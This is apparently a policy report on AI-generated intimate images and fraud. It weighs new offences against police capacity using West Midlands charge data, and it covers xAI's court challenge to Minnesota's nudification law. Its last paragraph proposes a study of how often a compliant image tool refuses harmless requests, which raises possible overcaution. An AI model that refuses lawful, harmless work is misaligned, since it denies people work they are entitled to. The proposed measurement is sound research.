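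Supporters of new offences point to conduct such as making a fake and keeping it. They would be wrong that the missing law is the main obstacle if the coding showed that few cases fell outside existing law, or if cases under a new offence stopped at the next step. English police will soon have the data to test this. If recorded creation offences in 2026–27 lead to charges no more often than sharing offences did in the West Midlands (2–3%), the missing law was only part of the problem. The new offence might still deter people or help victims get images removed, which charge rates would not measure.

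A third group thinks the main shortage is police capacity. In a 2025 report on AI and serious online crime, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued that British police are poorly equipped to deal with criminals' use of AI. It recommended an AI crime taskforce within the National Crime Agency. Many reported cases in which police had leads they did not follow would support this view.

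The West Midlands data give this view limited support for intimate images, because most cases with a suspect stalled for lack of the victim's support. But some victims may have given up because investigations were slow, so the two explanations overlap. To separate them, forces could send a random half of new cases to a specialist team, then compare the two halves by charge rate and the number of victims who withdrew. If the specialists did no better, more capacity of that kind would not solve the problem. For fraud, investigators would have to be able to follow money abroad, and extra British detectives cannot solve a case in which a foreign bank never answers.

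### The challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Most other deepfake laws do not target the tools (Fortune, 2026). xAI sued, arguing that Minnesota's law violates the constitutional right to free speech.

xAI says the law would forbid images that nobody regards as abuse. News From The States describes one of its examples, an AI-generated picture posted by President Trump that shows him, the vice president and other officials in bathing suits. The definition of "intimate part" includes the breast, so xAI argues that a picture of bare-chested men could break the law.

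The state has reasons to think the law can survive. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says in its brief that xAI accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in blocking such images. The office also stresses that xAI brought a facial challenge, one against the law as a whole, before the state had enforced it against anyone. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that the harm to the public from suspending it outweighed the harm to xAI, according to the ruling quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

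Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court then granted xAI's request to halt the law while the case continues. The order does not settle whether the law is constitutional. In earlier cases, four states successfully defended their laws against sharing intimate images, including Vermont in 2018, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Rulings on election deepfake laws have been less consistent. Fortune reports that courts have blocked a California law, while a Minnesota one has so far survived.

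The size of the overreach can partly be measured. Researchers could randomly sample the requests that a compliant image tool refuses and have people judge how many were for lawful, harmless pictures. If one refusal in a thousand blocked a harmless picture, the critics' practical objection would be weak, though a court could still find the law too broad. If one in three did, the law's supporters would have to explain why a narrower definition would not work. The companies hold these records, and xAI has an incentive to publish only the refusals that help its case, so an independent researcher would need access to all of them.
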